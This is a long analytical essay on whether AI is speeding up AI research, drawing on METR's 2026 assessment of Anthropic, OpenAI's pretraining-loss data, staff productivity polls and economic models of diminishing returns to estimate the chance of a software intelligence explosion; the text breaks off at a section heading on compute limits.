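At the July 2025 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, the AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts who held strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards full automation or a plateau well before it. The report warns that new evidence may not settle their disagreement, because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who expects a plateau can read the rise from 23% to 46% as agents finishing the easy jobs, while someone who expects full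 automation can read it as failures becoming less common every month.

The trend gives a rough idea of the timing. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If its agents' 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 25 hours by then, or three working days. A six-month project takes a person about 1,000 hours, and the horizon would not reach that until mid-2030. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would get there about a year earlier, and with the older doubling time of seven months, it would take until late 2031. These dates assume a steady trend, and agents would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

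A delay of three to five years would only postpone the start of a takeoff. Checking unreliable results is the human work most likely to still be needed after that, and it would stop being an obstacle as soon as agents learned to catch their own mistakes.

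## Has AI already made AI progress faster?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to, and at Anthropic they are. By October 2026, the company's models were gaining ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably caused most of the speedup. The implications for takeoff depend on whether the pace doubled once or is still rising.

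### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 of its people from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could see test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and the computing power used for training. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

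The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare two models that have no test in common, provided that results from other models link the tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

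"Twice as fast" here means gaining twice as many index points a year. In the index's formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed factor. If the odds on a test used to triple every year, at 1.9 times the pace they would grow by a factor of 3 to the power 1.9, or about eight, each year.

Much depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 without the newest models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. That explanation is hard to defend when the internal models are included.

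The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR's overall judgement is less precise. It would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3, and its team disagreed about the evidence. The finding was also not what METR would have expected. Improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a big increase in some other input.

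### Why AI gets most of the credit

METR thinks this input was mostly AI. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative. The interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls that figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

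If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This fits Anthropic's statement shortly before, in its August risk report, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic had also become less confident of that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

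Ruling out faster growth in training compute leaves other possible causes, including extra staff, more computing power for experiments, better data, or a good idea someone happened to have in 2025. METR had data on many of these, but readers can't see how it weighed them. Under the terms of the investigation, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the removed material included estimates of acceleration in training, the division of progress between computing, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions freely, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

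ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a finding of rapid progress could help the sale. METR takes no payment for such work, but AP reports that it receives access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates. These interests are a reason for caution, but the missing evidence is a bigger one.

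METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. This conclusion bears more directly on a slow takeoff than METR's others, but it is also the weakest. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Even if METR is right, its conclusion covers only 12 months, so a shortage that began to limit progress in 2029 could still make takeoff slow.

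### Other ways to read the doubling

Anthropic may have sped up because it was catching up, a possibility Todd raised in 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when the Mythos result was nearly the only evidence. Anthropic had been behind on the index, and a company that is behind can adopt methods its rivals have already shown to work. Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which hints that it was about five times larger, and a company can't keep making jumps of that size. METR's findings on training compute are evidence against this second explanation for the year as a whole, but weaker evidence against the first. If catching up explains the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should slow once it has no more of its rivals' methods to adopt.

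AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not yet doing much of the work at AI companies. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as Anthropic's without any feedback loop.

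The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to larger inputs. A lab that hires more researchers and gives them more chips should make faster progress even if none of them uses AI. Xataka also mentions hiring as a possible cause. But staff and computing power were already growing before October 2025. They could explain the change of pace only if they started growing faster, and METR has ruled that out only for training compute.

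The explanations also overlap because AI agents run on chips. When a laboratory spends ten times more on agents, an economist can count a larger input while METR counts research done by AI. Whether the speedup comes from higher spending or better agents matters for takeoff, because a laboratory can't increase its spending tenfold every year, whereas better agents could keep doing more for the same money.

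METR lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. AP suggests this could have happened if Anthropic understated its earlier progress. If the true earlier rate was 25% higher than the measured one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The earlier rate would have to be 90% higher than measured to eliminate the speed-up.

The index also favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much of AI research companies have really automated. The models could be improving twice as fast at checkable tasks and no faster at anything else. METR states its conclusion only for well-specified tasks and is less certain about the rest. But METR also notes that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effect on the real world, so the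 index could err in either direction.

The bias towards checkable tasks is the most serious of these readings for takeoff, because takeoff concerns general ability. The others reduce the share of the doubling that can be attributed to AI, and METR's 80% already partly allows for them.

### OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI's figures are a useful check, since rivals with AI tools as good as Anthropic's should have sped up too. OpenAI's models have reportedly gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own capability index, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year for the best models from all developers on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had earlier fitted a trend of about 13.6 points a year to its own models, and 1.9 times that rate would be about 26.

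If the three indexes use the same scale, Anthropic's old pace was ordinary, which counts against the slow-baseline explanation, and its new pace is much faster than OpenAI's. But a shared scale is doubtful because the companies may use different tests. A growth rate averaged over several years would also hide a recent change, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much sharper change. The loss is an average, over many fragments of text that the model has not seen, of how surprised it was by the correct next fragment:

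$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the fragment that came next. OpenAI puts the loss on its main evaluation data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.91 means the model typically assigned the right fragment a probability of 40%. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the breakthroughs in mathematics came from a model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

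METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, would suggest a slowdown, because in these formulas each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before.

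But the factor of seven should be read with caution, because the loss barely changed in the earlier period. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's models had improved enormously in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and reasoning, which the loss doesn't measure. If the loss can barely change while models get much better, a sevenfold change in its slope doesn't mean they are now improving seven times faster.

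Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden real progress and made the earlier period look flatter than it was. The change is a weaker explanation for a steep fall two years later. OpenAI also concedes its evaluation data are limited.

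So OpenAI's models probably did start improving faster at prediction in 2026. The company's explanation, mainly long-term research and spending on computing, looks more like Imas and Garicano's than METR's. AI may have been the main cause at Anthropic and a minor one at OpenAI. Each company may also have misjudged the causes of its own progress.

### From twelve times to two

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The figure was about half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

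People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. METR had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

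The answers are even harder to use because a productivity gain is loosely defined. In the spring, Anthropic reported a median self-reported gain of about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff each did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. Someone who finishes a script in five minutes instead of an hour has had a twelvefold gain on that script, and may well report that figure in a poll.

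Even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a doubling overall. Amdahl's law, which Lambert used to show why extra agents help less and less, applies equally to work that AI leaves untouched. Suppose 45% of the work gets no faster and the remaining 55% goes 12 times faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2.0$$

With a gain of six instead of 12, the speed-up would have been 1.8. Doubling the staff's speed on the tasks where AI helps would have made the whole company only about 9% faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up to just 2.2. The 45% is an illustration, since nobody has published a measurement of it, but it could include work such as waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which result to trust. Reducing that share to 20%, with the gain still at 12, would raise the speed-up to 3.75, far more than another doubling of speed elsewhere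 would.

Code output is a better measure than polls because it doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out how large the true gain might be. He started from a standard economic formula for output that needs two kinds of work:

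$$Y = q_{\text{code}}^{\,\beta}\; q_{\text{other}}^{\,1-\beta}$$

*Y* is the value of a researcher's output, the two *q*'s are the amounts of code and of everything else, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and only code increases, eight times as much code gives √8 (about 2.8) times as much output.

This result barely changes if Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work. If code replaces other work easily, researchers would have moved most of their time into coding, so a fairly small gain in productivity per hour would be enough to produce eight times the code. If it doesn't, they would have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so each hour of coding must have become more than 20 times as productive. In both cases, the researcher's total output rises by somewhat less than three times.

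The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for each task, and correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about two. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of their own project, and some simply enjoy it. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

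A researcher who is 2.5 times as productive still needs chips for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast. METR's 80% implies the same figure. The match is partly luck, since the two estimates use different starting periods and rough assumptions, but it shows that code output can easily rise eightfold while research speeds up much less. A genuine twelvefold gain in labour would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above the range METR considers plausible.

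### Once, or again and again?

A single doubling of a laboratory's speed weakens one argument for slow takeoff, that AI can't noticeably speed up research while people still make the main decisions. It doesn't show that the next model will speed up research further. If AI has made coding very fast but hasn't sped up anything else, Amdahl's law predicts one large gain followed by almost none.

The difference between a single speedup and a continuing one soon becomes large. Progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace takes five if the pace doubles once and stays there. If the pace is instead twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the same progress takes two and a half years, and most of the remaining abilities would arrive near the end.

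An index that climbs faster in 2027 than in 2026, and faster again in 2028, would be evidence of a continuing rise, provided staff and computing power grow no faster than before. The share of research that AI leaves untouched should also be shrinking. One year of scores since October 2025 is too little to distinguish a steeper straight line from an upward curve. However, METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

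Even several years of accelerating progress would not prove that the loop could sustain itself, because a growing supply of chips might be causing the acceleration. The cleanest test would be for a laboratory to keep its staff and chips constant for two years and see whether it still improved faster in the second year than in the first. No company is likely to try that while it has competitors. The practical alternative is to estimate how much of each year's progress came from people, chips, data and AI, which requires the kind of figures that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

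## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

AI researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Hardly anyone in the takeoff debate denies this, but people disagree about whether better AI adds research effort fast enough to make up for it. For a laboratory in which AI does all the research, some estimates imply that it would and others that it wouldn't. In today's laboratories, where people still do much of the work, the feedback from better AI to faster research is probably too weak to sustain itself.

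### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research effort turns into new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and write it as

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it is rising, and *L* is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

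The exponent λ is lower when parallel researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless the laboratory adds researchers.

Better algorithms don't produce more human researchers, so a field staffed by people can keep up a steady pace only by hiring. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to

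$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. This ratio is the returns parameter from the formula for self-sustaining acceleration, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explains that it combines both drags in one number.

Suppose AI takes over when efficiency is doubling every four months, and λ is 0.6. The table compares two values of β.

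| | β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the start | 4 months | 4 months |
| Doubling time after ten doublings | 2 months | 11 months |
| Time taken by the first ten doublings | 2.4 years | 5.9 years |
| Time taken by the next ten | 1.2 years | 17 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, but the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce only in the second. The two cases look fairly similar for about the first year, then diverge sharply. Taken literally, the first column reaches infinite efficiency in under five years, although *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time.

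The ratio *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how strongly. If nobody duplicated work (λ = 1), the doubling time after ten doublings would be 23 months instead of 11 for an *r* of 0.8, and just over one month for an *r* of 1.2. Duplication therefore makes both the speedup and the slowdown more gradual.

### Estimating *r* from past research

*r* also describes human research, so researchers can estimate it even though nobody can observe a laboratory run entirely by AI. If a field has grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of its technology divided by the growth rate of its research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

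They illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the next takes only three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling needs more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

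Most of their empirical data comes from Epoch AI, which compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for a standard kind of logic problem | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
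| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Of these figures, Forethought gives the most weight to the one for image recognition. Its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so it doesn't exclude a fizzle. A preliminary analysis suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimate twice. The studies behind it mostly measured how much less computing power it took to train a system to a given standard. They left out gains from later stages of training and better scaffolds, which might double *r*, and new abilities, which might double it again. Including these gains gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power had grown throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. They concluded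 that a software intelligence explosion was at least decently likely, and that nobody could be confident either way.

The data are weak. A count of researchers doesn't reflect changes in their ability or tools. The figure for algorithms in general is weaker still. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and most programmers don't invent algorithms. The two possible doublings are guesses, as is the reduction for fixed chips, which roughly halves the range. Applying that reduction to the image-recognition estimate alone would give 0.7. The case that *r* is above 1 therefore depends heavily on the allowance for new abilities and later training, which is plausible but unmeasured.

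Cunningham and colleagues count computing power for experiments as part of research effort, which partly addresses this problem. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled every year. Staff at the leading laboratories and computing power for experiments had each roughly tripled every year too, so *r* comes out at 1, which is the threshold.

That result depends on which estimate of progress they choose. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, the pace they calculate from the cost of matching GPT-2, *r* is 0.8. With another estimate they cite, a tenfold yearly rise for the whole process of building a model, *r* is 2.1. Research effort is also hard to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share is now large, research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and *r* is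 lower than these figures.

Two other arguments from 2026 use spending instead of headcount. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each unit of AI progress was costing more than the last, and that their model suggests ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports an objection to METR's study of Anthropic, that the company's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Both observations show that β is above zero, but not that *r* is below 1, because progress can cost more every year while a growing AI workforce supplies the extra effort. Spending and capability are also measured in different units, and because an index point already stands for a percentage gain in efficiency, a straight line on the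 index can represent exponential progress.

### The argument from the history of science

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that science is already a self-improving system. Its discoveries give scientists better mathematics, instruments and computers, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet Chollet judged that progress had been roughly linear, because later discoveries take more effort and researchers in a larger community spend more of their time on training and on keeping up with each other's work. He expected the same frictions to prevent an intelligence explosion in AI.

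The philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He focused on what he called the growth assumption, that the general intelligence of self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. He argued that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders had supplied little. He also gave reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as with the strength of chess programs.

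The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones, which New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* summarises. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for half a century, but the effective number of researchers needed to keep up that pace had risen nearly 20-fold since 1971. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose between sixfold and more than 20-fold, depending on what counts as crop research, but yields grew no faster.

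Chips are a surprisingly poor example for sceptics of an explosion. Over about four decades, the transistor count doubled roughly 20 times while the number of researchers rose 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, which makes *r* about 5. Forethought gives a similar figure for graphics chips and about 7 for computing hardware over a longer period, though it warns that both may be too high. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply. Crops are a better example for sceptics, because even if yields doubled while research effort rose by those amounts, *r* would be only about 0.2 to 0.4.

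Both industries needed more and more researchers to keep up a steady pace, yet one is well above the threshold and the other well below it. So Chollet and Thorstad are right that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't tell us whether an AI workforce would keep up. Science as a whole is also a poor test of the loop, because a discovery that doubles a theory's power doesn't double the number of scientists.

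Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear would be stronger evidence, since linear gains from exponentially growing effort imply a very low *r*. But the claim depends on how one measures a discovery. Growth in transistor counts is also linear if each doubling counts as one advance. AI efficiency is easier to measure than scientific importance, and it has grown exponentially.

Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger. A sustained explosion needs *r* to stay above 1, and past data can't establish that it will. Some improvements have low limits. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, for instance, can get at most twice as fast. Interconnects revives the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a complexity brake, which suggests a steeper decline because each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder. Eth and Davidson agree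 that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do, but they see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above human ability. The first systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computing to train than a human brain uses while a person grows up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

### How strong is the loop now?

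Even a high *r* does not produce an explosion if AI supplies only a small part of the research effort. To measure the current feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three terms of their formula separately. The best measured is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Studies of how capability depends on computing power suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The least known is how much research effort rises with capability, because nobody understands well how AI abilities turn into useful research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated how large this effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. If *r* is 1, each extra index point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

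They then compared this with a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15% even though the engineers' figure is probably too high.

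Ramez Naam was more pessimistic, calculating in his September guest post that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI will eventually improve itself without human help, but he expects diminishing returns to prevent runaway improvement unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

The disagreement is mostly about how much AI has raised research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers give a simple formula for the strength of the loop:

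$$\text{loop strength} = r \times 6.5 \times \frac{\ln(\text{gain in research effort})}{16}$$

The 6.5 measures how strongly capability responds to the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, and the 16 is the number of index points over which the gain happened. The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1.

| Evidence for the gain | Gain | Strength if *r* = 1 | Strength if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
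| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 1.6 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| METR's estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's pace | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Survey of Anthropic engineers, spring 2026 | 4 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Informal polls at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | 12 | 1.01 | 2.02 |

These gains come from different companies and periods, so the rows are illustrations rather than measurements. The last row is too high, since Anthropic's newest models are more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's findings imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Because some work is duplicated, that speedup takes 2.4 times as much research effort if λ is 0.6.

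The first row gives almost the low end of Naam's range, with a loop about five times too weak to reach the threshold. The last column shows how easily the sceptical conclusion could be overturned. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and *r* is about 2, the loop would already be above the threshold, even on the engineers' own estimate.

### Checking Naam's inputs

Naam's case rests partly on figures from OpenAI. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam recalls that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens.

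The number of experiments is an unreliable measure of research, though. It depends on how many chips the laboratory has, and agents that planned experiments better might learn more from the same number. Some of the tokens will also have gone into code, analysis and monitoring, which the count leaves out. The figure suggests that most of the extra activity added little, but it doesn't measure how much was added.

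His second line of evidence concerns λ. In Eth and Davidson's paper-writing example, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assumes that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, which makes λ about 1.4. Naam compares these assumptions with experiments on teams of AI agents. In the clearest tests of larger teams, performance on hard problems sometimes levelled off, and at best it rose logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in the number of agents brought the same small gain. If AI research worked the same way, λ would keep shrinking as the number of agents grew, and so would *r*.

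This is a real weakness in the explosive models, and a λ above 1 is hard to believe for any large group of researchers. But the experiments tested whether more agents could solve a harder problem. Much of AI research consists of ideas that agents can test independently, and extra agents should help more with that work. A laboratory can also use better algorithms to make each AI researcher smarter instead of running more copies. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like.

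Some of Naam's other inputs have since changed. According to Noahpinion, he argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's study of Anthropic contradicts this, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows that Naam's claim that agents could reliably finish only very short research tasks held up in OpenAI's October data.

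If *r* is 1, the METR figure implies that the loop is about three times too weak to sustain itself, compared with Naam's estimate of five to ten times. His conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining still looks right, but the shortfall has probably shrunk.

The least-known term can also be estimated from a laboratory's budget. Cunningham and colleagues reason that a sensible company will spend more on whatever contributes more to research, so the share of its research spending that goes on running AI models should show how much those models contribute. From earlier studies, they estimate that a model one index point better is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. Multiplying that percentage by the spending share gives the rise in research effort per index point.

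To reach the 15% threshold, the share of research spending that goes to running models would have to be between half and all of it. At a tenth, the loop would be five to ten times too weak, which matches Naam's range. No laboratory has published this share. OpenAI's hundredfold increase could mean that coding agents went from 0.1% of its research computing to 10%, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications. Outsiders would learn more about the loop from one published percentage each year than from most benchmarks.

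### Why a long acceleration remains possible

All these estimates average over a year or more of progress, but the strength of the loop is changing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than human researchers about what to do next in AI research about half the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If each new index point adds more research effort than the one before, the loop could cross the threshold while its average strength is still well below it.

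Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, explain in a note for METR why they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They list many things that could stop one early, including shortages of data or computing power and AI that is good at improving only certain algorithms. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. Their own calibration is loose, and they call it a first draft.

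It may also be hard to tell when the loop crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the loop like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares how much each improvement helps later research with how quickly that research gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. More staff or chips can produce very fast progress even when the number is below 1, and progress may look ordinary for some time when the number is only just above 1. The number can also fall back below 1 as easy improvements run out, so a real acceleration can be temporary.

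Burtsev argues that measuring a single company can miss an acceleration that several companies sustain together. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own and gain another 0.5 from improvements that spread from the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration, although neither could do so alone. Both METR's study of Anthropic and OpenAI's figures about itself could miss this effect.

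Even an *r* below 1 would not guarantee a slow takeoff, because automating research could cause a large jump in effort at the start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, by working ten times faster and never stopping. With λ at 0.6, replacing every researcher would make progress about ten times as fast. If *r* were 0.8 and efficiency had been tripling every year, the pace would then take about five and a half years to fall back to its level before automation. Diminishing returns alone would keep takeoff slow only if *r* were far below 1 or the initial jump were small. The size of the jump depends largely on whether a laboratory can benefit from 50 times as much thinking without more chips for experiments.

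## Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

An automated laboratory could do 50 times as much thinking as before and still have only its old chips to test ideas on. If progress depends mainly on testing, most of the new AI researchers will be waiting for chips and the feedback loop will stall. Estimates of how well thinking can replace testing range from very well to not at all, and one pair of economists got both answers from the same data. A shortage of computing power would probably limit an acceleration at some point. But it would keep takeoff slow only if better algorithms did little to reduce the computing power that experiments need.

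### Why ideas wait for chips

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a neural network will help, so they have to test it, often on models of several sizes because some improvements fade as models grow. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 tests a week and its staff propose about 100. The laboratory then adds AI researchers that propose 100,000 a week. The AI researchers can help pick the best 100, design them better and stop failing tests early, but the chips still can't run many more tests than before.

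There may be plenty of computing power for the thinking part of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips for running models can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a problem that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than current models.

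A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so the two uses compete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only the chips that run researchers and deliberately leaves out experiments. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations, which sample from published estimates. When one doesn't occur, the usual reason is that the computing power needed to run each AI researcher doesn't fall enough, so the AI workforce grows too slowly. Including experiments could only lower the 49%.

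### A ceiling on speed

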